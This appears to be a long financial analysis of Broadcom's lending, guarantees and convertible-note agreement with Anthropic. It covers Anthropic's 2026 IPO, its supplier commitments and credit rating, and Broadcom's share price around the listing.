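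Broadcom would also need enough cash to cover its guarantees. At the start of May it had $19.6 billion in cash and an unused credit line of $7.5 billion, and its operations had generated $10.5 billion in the previous quarter. The most it could owe under the two deals combined is $72.5 billion, almost seven quarters of operating cash flow at that rate. Broadcom is unlikely ever to owe that much, since the chips would have to be worthless while both guarantees were at their peak. Its cash flow should also grow with its AI sales. A more realistic bill of $10 billion to $25 billion would be painful but affordable.

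Broadcom would have to pay, though, just as its largest custom-chip customer was buying less and while it still owed its own suppliers. It has warned that it might then need to borrow and might not get acceptable terms. Broadcom has also separately agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, and a default would put at risk whatever Anthropic had drawn.

According to KSL, the rating agency Moody's described Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would increase if it did several such deals in a short time. Broadcom did two in less than five months. If it financed the other half of Anthropic's 2027 equipment on the October terms, the combined ceiling on its guarantees would rise to about $116 billion, before any reduction for rent Anthropic had already paid.

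## Broadcom's agreement to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion

Broadcom's guarantees protect other companies that lend against Anthropic's chips. Under a separate agreement, Broadcom would itself lend to Anthropic by accepting up to $42 billion of convertible notes in place of rent. The agreement took effect on 31 March 2026, six days before Anthropic (2026) announced its expanded TPU partnership with Google and Broadcom.

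### Paying rent with notes

Anthropic can cover each quarterly fee on the equipment it leases from Broadcom by issuing Broadcom a note for the same amount, which it repays later with interest. Under the contract, which Rijo found among the exhibits to the prospectus, Broadcom can't pay out any drawn amount in cash, so Anthropic can't use the notes for salaries, electricity or another supplier's chips.

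The notes carry 9 percent interest a year, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it, and then owes interest on the larger sum. A $1 billion note would grow as follows if Anthropic left it unpaid:

| Time unpaid | Owed at 9% | Owed at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.09 billion | $1.14 billion |
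| 3 years | $1.31 billion | $1.47 billion |
| 5 years | $1.56 billion | $1.90 billion |

Suppose Anthropic used the whole $42 billion in equal amounts over 20 quarters, or $2.1 billion a quarter. With interest of 2.25 percent a quarter, it would owe Broadcom at the end:

$2.1 billion × (1.0225²⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ $52.3 billion

About $10 billion of that would be interest. The sum assumes that added interest doesn't count towards the $42 billion limit.

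Broadcom would earn 9 percent interest on Anthropic's notes, almost twice the rate it pays on its own debt, in return for taking much more risk. In the six months to 3 May, Broadcom recorded $1.58 billion of interest expense on about $67 billion of debt, a yearly rate of about 4.7 percent. The companies agreed on the 9 percent rate before Anthropic's private fundraising in May and its IPO, so it may be more than Anthropic would have to pay today.

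Broadcom would still have to pay for the equipment while it waited for Anthropic to pay. At a gross margin of 60 percent, equipment sold for $42 billion costs $16.8 billion to supply, which is most of the cash Broadcom held at the start of May. Broadcom could spread that cost over several years, but it would be giving Anthropic far more credit than it normally gives its customers. In May, all its customers together owed it $10.8 billion in unpaid bills, about a quarter of what Anthropic alone could owe under the notes.

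Broadcom can designate a financing partner, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, so it may not have to hold the notes itself. The partner would presumably pay Broadcom in cash and collect from Anthropic later. Broadcom would shed less risk if the partner asked for a guarantee, as the senior lenders did in both SPV deals.

Readers of Broadcom's accounts could easily have missed the agreement. It took effect during the quarter that ended on 3 May, but the $42 billion isn't in the table of commitments in Broadcom's report for that quarter. The table covers only what the company has agreed to buy, not credit to customers.

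Broadcom's finance chief has said that the company avoids direct financing. The notes fit that statement only on a narrow reading. Broadcom won't give Anthropic cash, it can bring in a partner, and the SPV deals suggest that it would rather have outside lenders pay for the chips. But by accepting notes instead of payment, Broadcom is in effect lending Anthropic the money. If no partner wanted the notes, Broadcom would presumably have to keep them.

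### What conversion would give Broadcom

The notes can convert into Anthropic shares. The number of shares depends on the conversion price, the amount of debt Broadcom would give up for each share. Rijo found that Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in the financing contracts it published, which US rules allow when a company treats a term as confidential and considers it immaterial to investors. Any share count for Broadcom's notes is therefore only illustrative.

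The table assumes that Broadcom converts $42 billion of notes, before interest, and that Anthropic issues no other new shares after the IPO.

| Conversion price | New shares for Broadcom | Share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 840 million | 5.9% |
| $83 (the IPO price) | 506 million | 3.6% |
| $120 | 350 million | 2.6% |

Even at $120 a share, Broadcom's holding would be about 30 times as large as the one it bought in the private placement. Broadcom would still have little say in how Anthropic is run, because its converted shares would probably be non-voting Class N stock, like those it bought in the placement. Anthropic described the holders of Class N stock in its amended prospectus as mainly "strategic business partners". Class N shares generally become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer, so Broadcom could sell its stake on the stock market if no other restriction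 applied.

In a similar arrangement, Amazon, another Anthropic supplier, invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes from 2023 to 2025, and these are now converting into non-voting preferred stock, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon invested cash, whereas Broadcom would give up rent if it converted. Anthropic would then in effect have paid for its computing equipment with its own shares.

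Conversion makes sense for Broadcom if Anthropic's shares do well. With a fixed conversion price of $83, a $1 billion note would convert into about 12 million shares. Those 12 million shares would be worth $1.45 billion at a share price of $120, but only $480 million at $40. At the lower price, Broadcom would do better to keep the note and wait for repayment, if the contract let it choose.

By converting the loan into shares, Broadcom would also give up its claim as a creditor. In a bankruptcy, creditors are paid before shareholders, who often get nothing. Until Broadcom sold the shares, the value of its holding would rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. On a holding worth $42 billion, a 10 percent fall would cost Broadcom $4.2 billion, or almost 40 percent of the operating income it reported for the quarter to 3 May.

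### The deposit and the default clauses

In April 2026, Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more in certain circumstances, KSL reported. Anthropic can't spend the money on anything else, and Broadcom can presumably claim it if Anthropic fails to pay.

Reuters didn't report the size of the deposit, so Broadcom's exposure is hard to judge. If Anthropic had drawn $10 billion of notes and the account held $2 billion, Broadcom's unprotected claim would be $8 billion. Lenders often require top-ups to a deposit when a borrower gets weaker. If this contract requires them, Anthropic would have to set aside more cash just when it was running short.

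Anthropic warned in its prospectus that if it missed certain payments or broke certain other contractual promises, a substantial part of its lease obligations could become due immediately.

Suppose Anthropic owed $2 billion a quarter on a lease with four years left. Normally it would need to find $2 billion every three months. If it defaulted and the whole lease accelerated, it would owe:

$2 billion × 16 quarters = $32 billion

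The same default would also limit Anthropic's ability to cover these payments with the $42 billion of notes. This would protect Broadcom from having to lend a large sum to a customer that had just broken its contract. It would also give Anthropic's managers a reason to pay the rent with notes early if they saw a cash shortage coming, before a default restricted the notes' use.

The contract sets a 13 percent rate for notes issued during a Breach Period, so a breach apparently doesn't always prevent Anthropic from issuing more notes. A mild breach might only make the credit more expensive, while a serious default could also bring acceleration. Other creditors would probably notice either way, and a company that started paying its largest equipment bills with notes at 9 or 13 percent would find it harder to borrow elsewhere on good terms.

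### A supplier that is also a lender

Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's role as both hardware supplier and financing partner creates "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing power. It also said that Broadcom's decisions about prices and hardware could limit how much equipment Anthropic can get.

Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that Broadcom has treated Anthropic badly. Still, a conflict could arise if Anthropic was slow to pay its rent when Broadcom had a shipment of new chips ready. Broadcom's sales managers would want to deliver the chips and record the revenue. As a lender, Broadcom might prefer to hold the chips back until Anthropic paid, or send them to Google, which uses the same TPUs and can pay for them itself. Anthropic could then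 lose computing capacity because of a dispute about credit.

The notes could also weaken Anthropic's position in price negotiations. A customer with cash can threaten to spend it on Amazon's Trainium chips or Nvidia's GPUs. But the notes can only fund equipment leased from Broadcom, so Anthropic would lose that credit by switching. If Anthropic came to depend on the notes, Broadcom could charge more or be slower to offer its best terms.

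Broadcom's shareholders should worry that its managers could be tempted to lend to Anthropic too freely. Perhaps half of Broadcom's AI revenue forecast for fiscal 2027 depends on Anthropic. If Anthropic were about to order less, the managers could protect the forecast by offering easier credit. Sales would then hold up for a while, even though Anthropic had become less able to pay.

### The case against circular financing

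In circular financing, a supplier lends to, guarantees or invests in its own customer. Broadcom has agreed to do all three for Anthropic. KSL's story describes the relationship as a prime example of the reciprocal spending that has worried Wall Street's AI sceptics.

One problem is that sales on credit are weaker evidence of demand than cash sales. If a supplier makes chips for $40 and sells them for $100, lending the customer the full price, it reports a gross profit of $60 but has $40 less cash than before. It collects that profit only if the customer repays the loan, and if the customer fails, it also loses the $40. Before the outcome is known, investors may value the supplier as if the profit were certain and expect it to keep growing.

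If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose future orders from its largest custom-chip customer. At the same time, it might not recover the notes and might have to pay the lenders under its guarantees. The notes could reach $42 billion and the guarantees are capped at $72.5 billion, for a total of $114.5 billion, about as much as the AI revenue Broadcom expects in all of fiscal 2027. Broadcom would almost certainly lose much less than that on the notes and guarantees, but the total doesn't include the lost orders.

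Rising valuations can hide these risks for a long time. Anthropic's valuation depends on fast growth, which requires chips, and suppliers' credit helps it get them. Broadcom's valuation depends partly on sales to Anthropic, and a strong share price makes it easier for Broadcom to offer more credit. If investors lost confidence in either company, this process would reverse. Outsiders would struggle to see how far the reversal had gone, because much of the information about Anthropic's financing is in its suppliers' filings. Cape Fear Advisors had to piece together the $35 billion chip financing from four other companies' filings.

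Robert Leitao, a managing partner of Rothschild & Co, told Reuters that the industry had made "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all this financing. Mike Harrison, who downgraded Broadcom in November, works for Rothschild's brokerage arm, so their views may not be entirely independent. Jenny Harrington and Jim Cramer raised similar concerns about the $63 billion deal on television in October. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research stressed competition between suppliers, saying that Nvidia was using its balance sheet on a massive scale and Broadcom was "having to follow suit".

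The best-known precedent is the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent new telephone and internet companies money to buy their equipment, so suppliers competed on credit as well as on price and quality. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, one of these customers. When investors stopped funding the new carriers, many of them defaulted and stopped ordering at the same time. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, after Lucent refused to advance it more money, and sued Lucent for $10 billion.

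Goldberg's remark suggests that competition is again pushing suppliers to offer credit they might otherwise avoid. The Winstar case shows that a supplier can get into trouble by stopping its loans as well as by making them. If Anthropic ever tried to pay with notes and Broadcom refused because of an alleged default, the two companies could easily end up in court while Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer was short of computing power.

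### How good the replies are

The notes are a reserve, and companies tend to draw on a reserve when they are short of money, which is when lending to them is most dangerous. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it didn't expect to sell any notes before the IPO, and if that proved right, Broadcom held none when the IPO closed on 20 November. That is limited evidence that the lending is safe, because most of the new TPU capacity arrives from 2027, so Anthropic probably had little rent to pay Broadcom before the IPO, with or without notes.

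A second reply is that outside lenders provide most of the money. The two SPV deals raised about $98 billion, more than twice the limit on the notes. When Broadcom announced the second deal, Hock Tan said it showed that "there is capital available to finance such growth". That is true of the cash, but much less true of the risk. Broadcom's maximum payment under both deals is about 74 percent of the money raised:

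$72.5 billion ÷ $98 billion = 74%

Outside lenders do take the first losses, but the deals don't show that they would have financed Anthropic's chips on similar terms without Broadcom.

The SPVs may also reduce Broadcom's exposure because the notes cover only fees Anthropic owes to Broadcom, not rent it owes to an SPV. Each batch of equipment that moves to an SPV could therefore leave less for the notes to cover, unless Broadcom designates the SPV or its lenders as the financing partner. The October deal was part of the compute agreement Broadcom had announced earlier, so it may already have replaced some of the leasing the notes were meant to support. In that case, Broadcom would never face the full $42 billion and the full guarantees at once.

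Nvidia's example is a poor defence of the loan, which Dina also describes as following Nvidia's lead. A common practice can still be risky, as the telecom companies showed, and if every large chip supplier finances its customers, a slump in AI spending would hurt them all at once. Still, Broadcom might see little choice, because it could lose Anthropic's order if Nvidia offers chips with financing and Broadcom offers only chips.

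The strongest reply to the concern about circular financing is that people outside the AI industry pay for Claude. If Anthropic used all $42 billion of notes evenly over five years, it would borrow $8.4 billion a year, about 12 percent of its annualized revenue of $68 billion. The prospectus includes case studies of Walmart, Verizon and the drug maker Lilly, which don't depend on Broadcom for the money they spend on Claude. Anthropic chose customers who would impress investors, but its revenue is far too large to come only from companies that finance one another.

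This is also the main difference from many of the telecom borrowers, which built networks before they had enough customers to pay for them. Anthropic had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, but it has committed to spend far more than it currently earns, so its current revenue doesn't show whether it can pay for equipment arriving in 2028. The circular-financing objection would become much more convincing if Anthropic's sales grew more slowly and it used more credit from suppliers.

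### Why Anthropic may not need the notes

The IPO makes Anthropic less likely to use the notes in the next year or two. Paying $10 billion of rent with notes would cost it about $930 million in interest in the first year, while the $10 billion in cash it kept would earn only $400 million at an assumed 4 percent. With more than $100 billion of new money, Anthropic has little reason to accept that loss. As a listed company, it can also sell bonds or more shares to the public, perhaps on better terms than Broadcom's.

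If the notes' conversion price is fixed, a rise in Anthropic's share price makes them more expensive. For example, if the conversion price is $83 and the shares rise to $120, anyone who could convert a new note immediately would get $1.45 billion of shares for $1 billion of rent, and Anthropic's other shareholders would bear the difference. If the conversion price moves with the market, a higher share price no longer gives Anthropic this reason to avoid the notes.

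Anthropic may still want to use Broadcom's notes for other reasons. It might need its cash for suppliers that don't offer credit, or want to hold more cash before a year of heavy spending. Google can also tie $30 billion of its support to revenue targets, according to Rijo, so that money might not be available if sales disappointed. Broadcom's notes would then become more attractive, unless Anthropic had already defaulted.

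The listing also makes it easier for Broadcom to pass the notes on to a financing partner. Before the IPO, a partner would have had to estimate the value of Anthropic's shares from occasional private sales. Now it can see a market price every trading day, and it could probably sell shares from converted notes without looking for a private buyer. Broadcom might therefore get better terms from a partner, even if Anthropic used more of the notes than expected.

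Broadcom benefits most directly because Anthropic can now pay more of its rent in cash. Broadcom can use that cash immediately to pay its own suppliers, instead of holding a claim on a customer it already depends on. It would lose the 9 percent interest and any gain from conversion, but its shareholders would probably accept that trade.

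## What the IPO money can cover

Anthropic raised just under $117 billion after fees from the IPO and the private placement. That would cover nearly all of the $125.2 billion TPU lease, but the lease is only about a seventh of what Anthropic has committed to spend. The money also isn't reserved for Broadcom's equipment. Anthropic says the proceeds are for general corporate purposes, including compute and infrastructure, so its managers can pay any supplier or keep the cash.

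### Revenue, losses and cash

In September, Reuters reported from the draft prospectus that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) gives detailed figures that add up to that total. Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and operating expenses of $12.65 billion, so its operating loss was about $8 billion. The other $34 billion was a non-cash charge for its convertible notes.

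| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | $42 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $80.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $23.3 billion |

The same charge caused most of the net losses in 2026. It should shrink after the listing, because the notes Amazon already held convert into shares at an IPO, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

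The operating results are a better guide to whether Anthropic can pay for the computing capacity it rents. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it spent $5.0 billion on capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts, and booked $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

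*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to replace the short-notice capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available. The leased TPUs are long-term capacity, so if Anthropic ran short of money, it would probably give up the expensive short-term rentals first, which protects Broadcom with or without an IPO.

Anthropic's revenue is less certain than its costs. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract and could stop spending, and two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. Nolan also reported that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

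Anthropic had $146.6 billion available on 30 September, including an unused credit line. The line is for $15 billion, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级”* (2026). If all of it was available, Anthropic had about $131.6 billion in cash and short-term investments. Adding the IPO money gives:

$131.6 billion + $117 billion = $248.6 billion

At the end of 2025 Anthropic had only $20.3 billion. Most of the increase before the IPO came from investors, who put in $95 billion in two private rounds in February and May 2026.

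### The five-year TPU lease

Comparisons of the IPO with the lease usually start from the headline figure of $81 billion:

$81 billion ÷ $125.2 billion = 65%

If Anthropic paid the lease evenly, it would owe about $25 billion a year. At that rate, $81 billion would cover a little over three years. But the $117 billion Anthropic actually received is 93 percent of the lease, enough for about four years and eight months.

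Reuters reported the total rent and the five-year term but no yearly amounts. The rent will probably start low and rise, because the equipment arrives in stages starting in 2027. The largest payments would then come due around the end of the decade, when Anthropic may already have spent the IPO money on something else.

Anthropic's total rent for Broadcom-related equipment may be higher. Dina put the total for these leases at about $161.2 billion, $36 billion more than the TPU lease. The difference is close to the $35 billion financing from June and may be the rent on the equipment it financed, although five years of rent would normally exceed the purchase price. The IPO money would cover 73 percent of the $161.2 billion.

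Even before the IPO, Anthropic had enough cash to pay the entire $125.2 billion, if it had owed nothing to anyone else.

### What Anthropic owes other suppliers

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | $121.3 billion | 7 to 10 years | Anthropic must pay for any shortfall in use |
| Amazon Web Services | $110 billion | 10 years from April 2026 | Probably firm |
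| Microsoft Azure | $31.4 billion | 7 to 10 years | Probably firm |
| SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion | Through 2029 | 90 days' notice on the main contract |
| Broadcom-related leases | $161.2 billion | 5 years for the TPU lease | A default can make much of the rent due at once |

The draft prospectus put Anthropic's expected spending with six partners at $518 billion or more. Anthropic either can't cancel about 80 percent of that spending or must pay it regardless of how much it uses. In the draft, the commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom came to $413.7 billion, almost exactly 80 percent of the $518 billion, so the Amazon and Microsoft contracts are probably among those Anthropic is bound to pay.

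SpaceX is the easiest large supplier to leave. It rents computers with Nvidia chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could be committed to as little as $3.75 billion. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, estimated that moving the work elsewhere in a hurry would cost another $3 billion to $5 billion. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI and sells models that compete with Anthropic's, could also end the contract and take the computers back.

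Several well-known figures describe the same commitments, so adding them together would double-count. The table lists the "more than $100 billion" that Anthropic promised Amazon in April as $110 billion, and the $30 billion Azure deal of November 2025 as $31.4 billion. The $84.5 billion includes the monthly payments to SpaceX. Broadcom's $63 billion financing and its $42 billion of notes pay for leased equipment and are not additional purchases.

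Anthropic also announced $50 billion of data centres with Fluidstack in November 2025. Fluidstack provides the sites for the first leased TPUs, so Anthropic may have to keep paying for some of those buildings to use Broadcom's chips.

Anthropic's commitments to all suppliers reached $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November and $900.9 billion in the one filed eight days later. These totals cover more contracts than the $518 billion, so only part of the difference is new spending. The commitment to Google Cloud rose from $111.1 billion in the draft to $121.3 billion in early November. Leases that had not yet started rose from about $50 billion at the end of 2025 to $321 billion six months later. Lango had warned that more cash would not make Anthropic safer if its commitments grew as fast, and in the months before the IPO its commitments grew faster than its cash.

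The total could prove too high or too low. Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) reported that about $186.2 billion of it depends on conditions or can be terminated before the supplier delivers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported that the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments.

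The Broadcom-related leases are about 18 percent of the $900.9 billion. If Anthropic divided the IPO money among its suppliers in that proportion, about $21 billion would go towards equipment from Broadcom. Broadcom would also get some of the money that Anthropic pays Google for TPUs.

### When the payments fall due

Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of its spending commitments in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with almost all the rest spread from 2031 to 2045. That schedule is much slower than Craig Manchuck, a bond fund manager at Osterweis Capital Management, suggested when he asked how anyone could price a company that had committed to spend $900 billion over the next two years.

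The first year looks manageable. Anthropic could pay for all of it from the cash it had before the IPO. The next three years and three months are harder, assuming that the $451.6 billion includes the first year:

$451.6 billion − $70.7 billion = $380.9 billion

$380.9 billion ÷ 3.25 years = $117.2 billion a year

All the money from the IPO would therefore cover about one year of commitments in that period. Anthropic plans to pay for most of them from its sales, so it is more useful to estimate how long the cash would last if sales stopped growing.

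Rolfes reported that Anthropic expected to spend 56 cents of each dollar of second-quarter revenue on computing. That would leave about $4 billion of other costs in the quarter, or $16 billion a year. If revenue stays at the third quarter's annual rate of $68 billion, Anthropic would have $52 billion a year for its commitments.

| | October 2026 to September 2027 | October 2027 to December 2030 |
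|---|---|---|
| Committed payments | $70.7 billion | $380.9 billion |
| Revenue left after other costs | $52.0 billion | $169.0 billion |
| Paid from cash reserves | $18.7 billion | $211.9 billion |

Anthropic would need $230.6 billion from its reserves by the end of 2030. The $131.6 billion it had before the IPO would run out around the middle of 2029, with much of the TPU rent still unpaid. With the IPO money, it would have about $18 billion left at the end of 2030.

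This example is only a rough guide. It assumes that sales stall, though they could fall, and that Anthropic signs no new contracts and stops renting capacity at short notice. It also treats every conditional commitment as firm, which makes the result look worse. Still, it gives the analysts' argument some support. The IPO does little for Broadcom in 2027, when Anthropic could pay anyway, but it could matter a lot from 2029.

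Anthropic's sales don't need to keep growing as fast as they have been. If the company kept spending 56 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, it would need about $209 billion of revenue a year, roughly three times the current rate, to support $117.2 billion of commitments.

### What lenders learn from a listed company

As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish quarterly results and audited annual accounts. Auditors normally only review the quarterly figures, and those for the third quarter of 2026 were unaudited. Even so, lenders now get far more information than they had in June, when Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) rated Anthropic before the first chip financing. 许's *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, citing the Financial Times, reports that KBRA saw revenue, adjusted operating income and a forecast for the second quarter, but no free cash flow. The agency used a risk score instead of a full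 financial model.

KBRA's rating was BB+, one step below investment grade. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reported in September that bankers for both companies were pressing for investment-grade ratings soon after the IPOs. Such a rating would let the companies borrow in the investment-grade corporate bond market, which is worth about $8.6 trillion and whose buyers include many insurers and pension funds.

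So far the IPO does not seem to have brought an investment-grade rating closer. Blackstone, which is providing junior debt for Anthropic's chips, had expected one, but by the end of October it was telling investors that the rating might be lower, according to EconoTimes' *FT* (2026). On 23 November, three days after the sale closed, Radar Digital reported that managers of large bond funds expected a rating in the BB range. The three main agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, had not yet published a rating.

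The bond managers therefore expected about the same rating that KBRA had given Anthropic before it raised another $117 billion. They seem more concerned about the commitments than about the cash. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, thought Anthropic's current debts were low enough for investment grade. He said the rating would depend on how the agencies viewed its future payments, its short history and its circular dealings with suppliers.

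### What a better rating would save

Under its credit line, for example, Anthropic would pay 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate with an A rating and 1.25 points with BBB−, the lowest investment grade. If it borrowed the full $15 billion, the difference would be only $75 million a year. Investment-grade ratings from two of the three main agencies could also release the guarantees and collateral behind the line.

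A better rating could save more on the chip leases. In the June deal, the junior notes, which depended on Anthropic's own credit, yielded about 8.5 percent. The senior notes, which Broadcom supported, paid 5.75 percent. If the $43.5 billion of first-lien loans in the October deal had to pay the higher rate, the extra interest would be:

$43.5 billion × 2.75% ≈ $1.2 billion in the first year

This overstates the effect of the rating alone, since junior lenders also charge more for being repaid last. Anthropic could afford $1.2 billion, which is less than 2 percent of its annualized revenue. The important question for Broadcom is whether lenders would finance the next batch of chips without its guarantee. They might if Anthropic gets an investment-grade rating, but if it is rated BB, Broadcom will probably have to keep offering support.

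The leases Anthropic has already signed may not get cheaper. A lender that agreed to a fixed rate before the IPO has no reason to lower it afterwards, unless the contract requires it or Anthropic can refinance. Any saving would come mainly from later deals, such as those for the other half of its 2027 equipment.

### Selling more shares and bonds

Anthropic can now raise money without negotiating with each investor. At the offer price, selling another 100 million shares would bring in $8.3 billion, enough for about four months of TPU lease payments if they are spread evenly. But Anthropic would get less if it had to sell after bad results, which is also when Broadcom would most want it to have the money.

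A newly listed company can also borrow quickly, as SpaceX did when it sold $25 billion of bonds in June 2026, the month it listed. SpaceX had said in its prospectus that it was committed to an investment-grade rating, and it received one from all three main agencies. CFi.CN reported that Anthropic made no comparable commitment in its prospectus. SpaceX's bonds soon fell in price, and buyers who lost money on them may want a higher interest rate from Anthropic.

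The listing also sets an end date for funding from Amazon, which had agreed to provide up to $20 billion in stages as it delivered computing capacity. In July, $15 billion of that remained. The agreement expires 30 months after an IPO, in May 2029. In the example of stalled sales, Anthropic would have run out of its earlier cash just after that.

### Whether Anthropic needed the IPO

Anthropic raised money easily as a private company, taking in $30 billion in February at a $380 billion valuation and $65 billion in May at a $965 billion valuation. Mowshowitz calculated that it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion, and concluded that it had spent very little. Given its cash and access to private funding, Anthropic did not need an IPO to pay its next few years of rent.

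Broadcom also made its supply and financing agreements with Anthropic before the IPO, announcing the last one 24 days before trading began. None seems to have required a successful IPO. If these agreements are what made Broadcom's forecasts believable, the IPO can't have contributed much to that.

However, the lenders in the October deal knew that an IPO was likely, because Anthropic had announced its draft filing on 1 June. Some may have lent partly for that reason. In early October, the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported in a headline that $18 billion of junior debt for Anthropic's chips had to wait for the IPO. Broadcom didn't guarantee that debt, so those lenders had the most reason to care how much cash Anthropic would have. Blackstone did commit money before the listing, but left room for others to join later.

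Anthropic raised almost twice as much from the IPO and the private placement as in its largest private round. The $26 billion from the private placement didn't require a listing, and nearly half of it had been promised earlier. The public bought about $91.6 billion of new shares, and it is far from certain that private investors would have provided that much so soon after May.

Private investors might have provided another $65 billion. In the example of stalled sales, that would have kept Anthropic paying until about the middle of 2030, a year longer than its existing cash would. The IPO would keep it paying past the end of that year, giving Broadcom at least six more months of protection than another private round. Those months come near the end of a five-year lease, when Anthropic should already have repaid much of the debt that Broadcom guarantees.

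## Broadcom's share price before and after the listing

Broadcom's shares closed at $329.17 on 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its prospectus. On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, they closed at $327.08. In between, they fell to $291.53 and rose to about $364, mostly because of news about other companies.

### The 33 percent fall

In the weeks before the listing, Broadcom's shares were about 33 percent below their June high, though the exact figure depends on the high and the day used. The shares set their record close on 2 June, at $481.57 according to AktienCheck or $480.77 according to SentiSense's *Broadcom AI Chip Revenue Soars, Yet Stock Slides After Q3 Beat*. They closed at $479.23 on 3 June, just before the first big drop. The 52-week intraday high was $495, according to *Broadcom Stock Is Down 26% From Its High* (Diaz, 2026), and presumably dates from the same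 few days.

A fall of 33 percent from the 3 June close gives:

$479.23 × (1 − 0.33) = $321.08

Broadcom closed at about that level on 9 November, ten days before the listing; AktienCheck's figures for the week imply a close of roughly $319.50. On 26 October the shares were already 33.5 percent below their $495 peak, but that compares an intraday high with a closing price, which makes the fall look about two percentage points bigger than a comparison of closing prices would.

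| Date in 2026 | Broadcom's share price | Below the record close |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | $481.57 (record close) | |
| 4 June | $418.91 (during trading) | 13% |
| 18 August | $380.00 (close) | 21% |
| 2 September | $367.24 (close) | 24% |
| 26 October | $329.17 (close) | 32% |
| 5 November | $291.53 (close) | 39% |
| 9 November | about $319.50 (implied close) | 34% |
| 13 November | $347.01 (close) | 28% |
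| 20 November | $306.97 (at midday) | 36% |
| 30 November | $327.08 (close) | 32% |

A share that has lost 33 percent has to rise by 49 percent to get back to where it started, because the rise is measured from a lower price:

$479.23 ÷ $321.08 = 1.49

Broadcom's market value was about $2.27 trillion on 3 June, so a fall of a third reduced it by roughly $750 billion, more than six times what Anthropic raised in November.

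### The June high and the forecast that ended it

Anthropic's IPO helped lift Broadcom's shares to the high from which their fall is measured. Anthropic announced its draft filing on 1 June, and Broadcom's shares rose more than 4 percent the next day. Invezz's *Why is AVGO up?* (2026) called Broadcom a direct beneficiary of a successful Anthropic IPO, almost five months before Luria's upgrade.

Two other pieces of news reached investors at about the same time. Alphabet announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI computing, some of which Google would probably spend on TPUs. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called Marvell, Broadcom's closest rival in custom chips, the "next trillion-dollar company". Barchart's *why is broadcom avgo stock rocketing higher today* treated his remark as an endorsement of custom chips in general. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the 4 percent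 gain was due to Anthropic.

Broadcom reported its second-quarter results after the market closed on 3 June. It forecast $16 billion in AI chip revenue for the next quarter, below the $17.2 billion analysts had expected, according to Moadel (2026) in *Broadcom Sinks 14% on Soft AI Chip Outlook Despite Earnings Beat*. It also repeated its forecast of more than $100 billion for fiscal 2027, though investors had hoped for an increase. The next day the shares fell as low as $403.01. They were trading at $418.91, down 12.6 percent, when Griffin (2026) recorded the price in *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Trading Down 12.6%*. About 80 million shares had been traded by then, more than three times the daily average.

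A 12.6 percent fall took about $286 billion off Broadcom's market value, for a forecast that was $1.2 billion, or 7 percent, short of expectations. Investors were therefore also paying less for each dollar of expected profit. Part of the explanation is how far the shares had just risen. Reuters' *Broadcom set to shed US$300 billion in value* (2026) reported that they had gained 15 percent in the two weeks before the results, after Marvell reported strong results of its own. Without that rally, the price would have been:

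$479.23 ÷ 1.15 = $416.72

The June drop therefore erased little more than two weeks of gains. Broadcom's shares were only 21 percent lower on 26 October than that price in late May. The figure of a third is accurate, but it is measured from an unusually high point.

The analysts' June estimate of $17.2 billion in AI revenue for the quarter was also too high. Broadcom reported $16.7 billion, which beat the company's forecast.

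### Google, Marvell and the September results

The shares recovered during the summer, then fell again. SentiSense put them at about $358 in early September, down almost 15 percent in a month, which implies a price of around $420 in early August. At that price, they had regained everything they had lost since the day of the June drop.

In August investors learned that Google had expanded its work with Marvell, which could take TPU business away from Broadcom. Broadcom's shares fell 4.6 percent on 19 August, from $380.00 to $362.48 (Griffin, 2026, *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Trading Down 4.6%*). That drop was less than a third of the decline from early August to early September, so the Marvell news explains at most part of the decline, unless investors had begun to act on it earlier.

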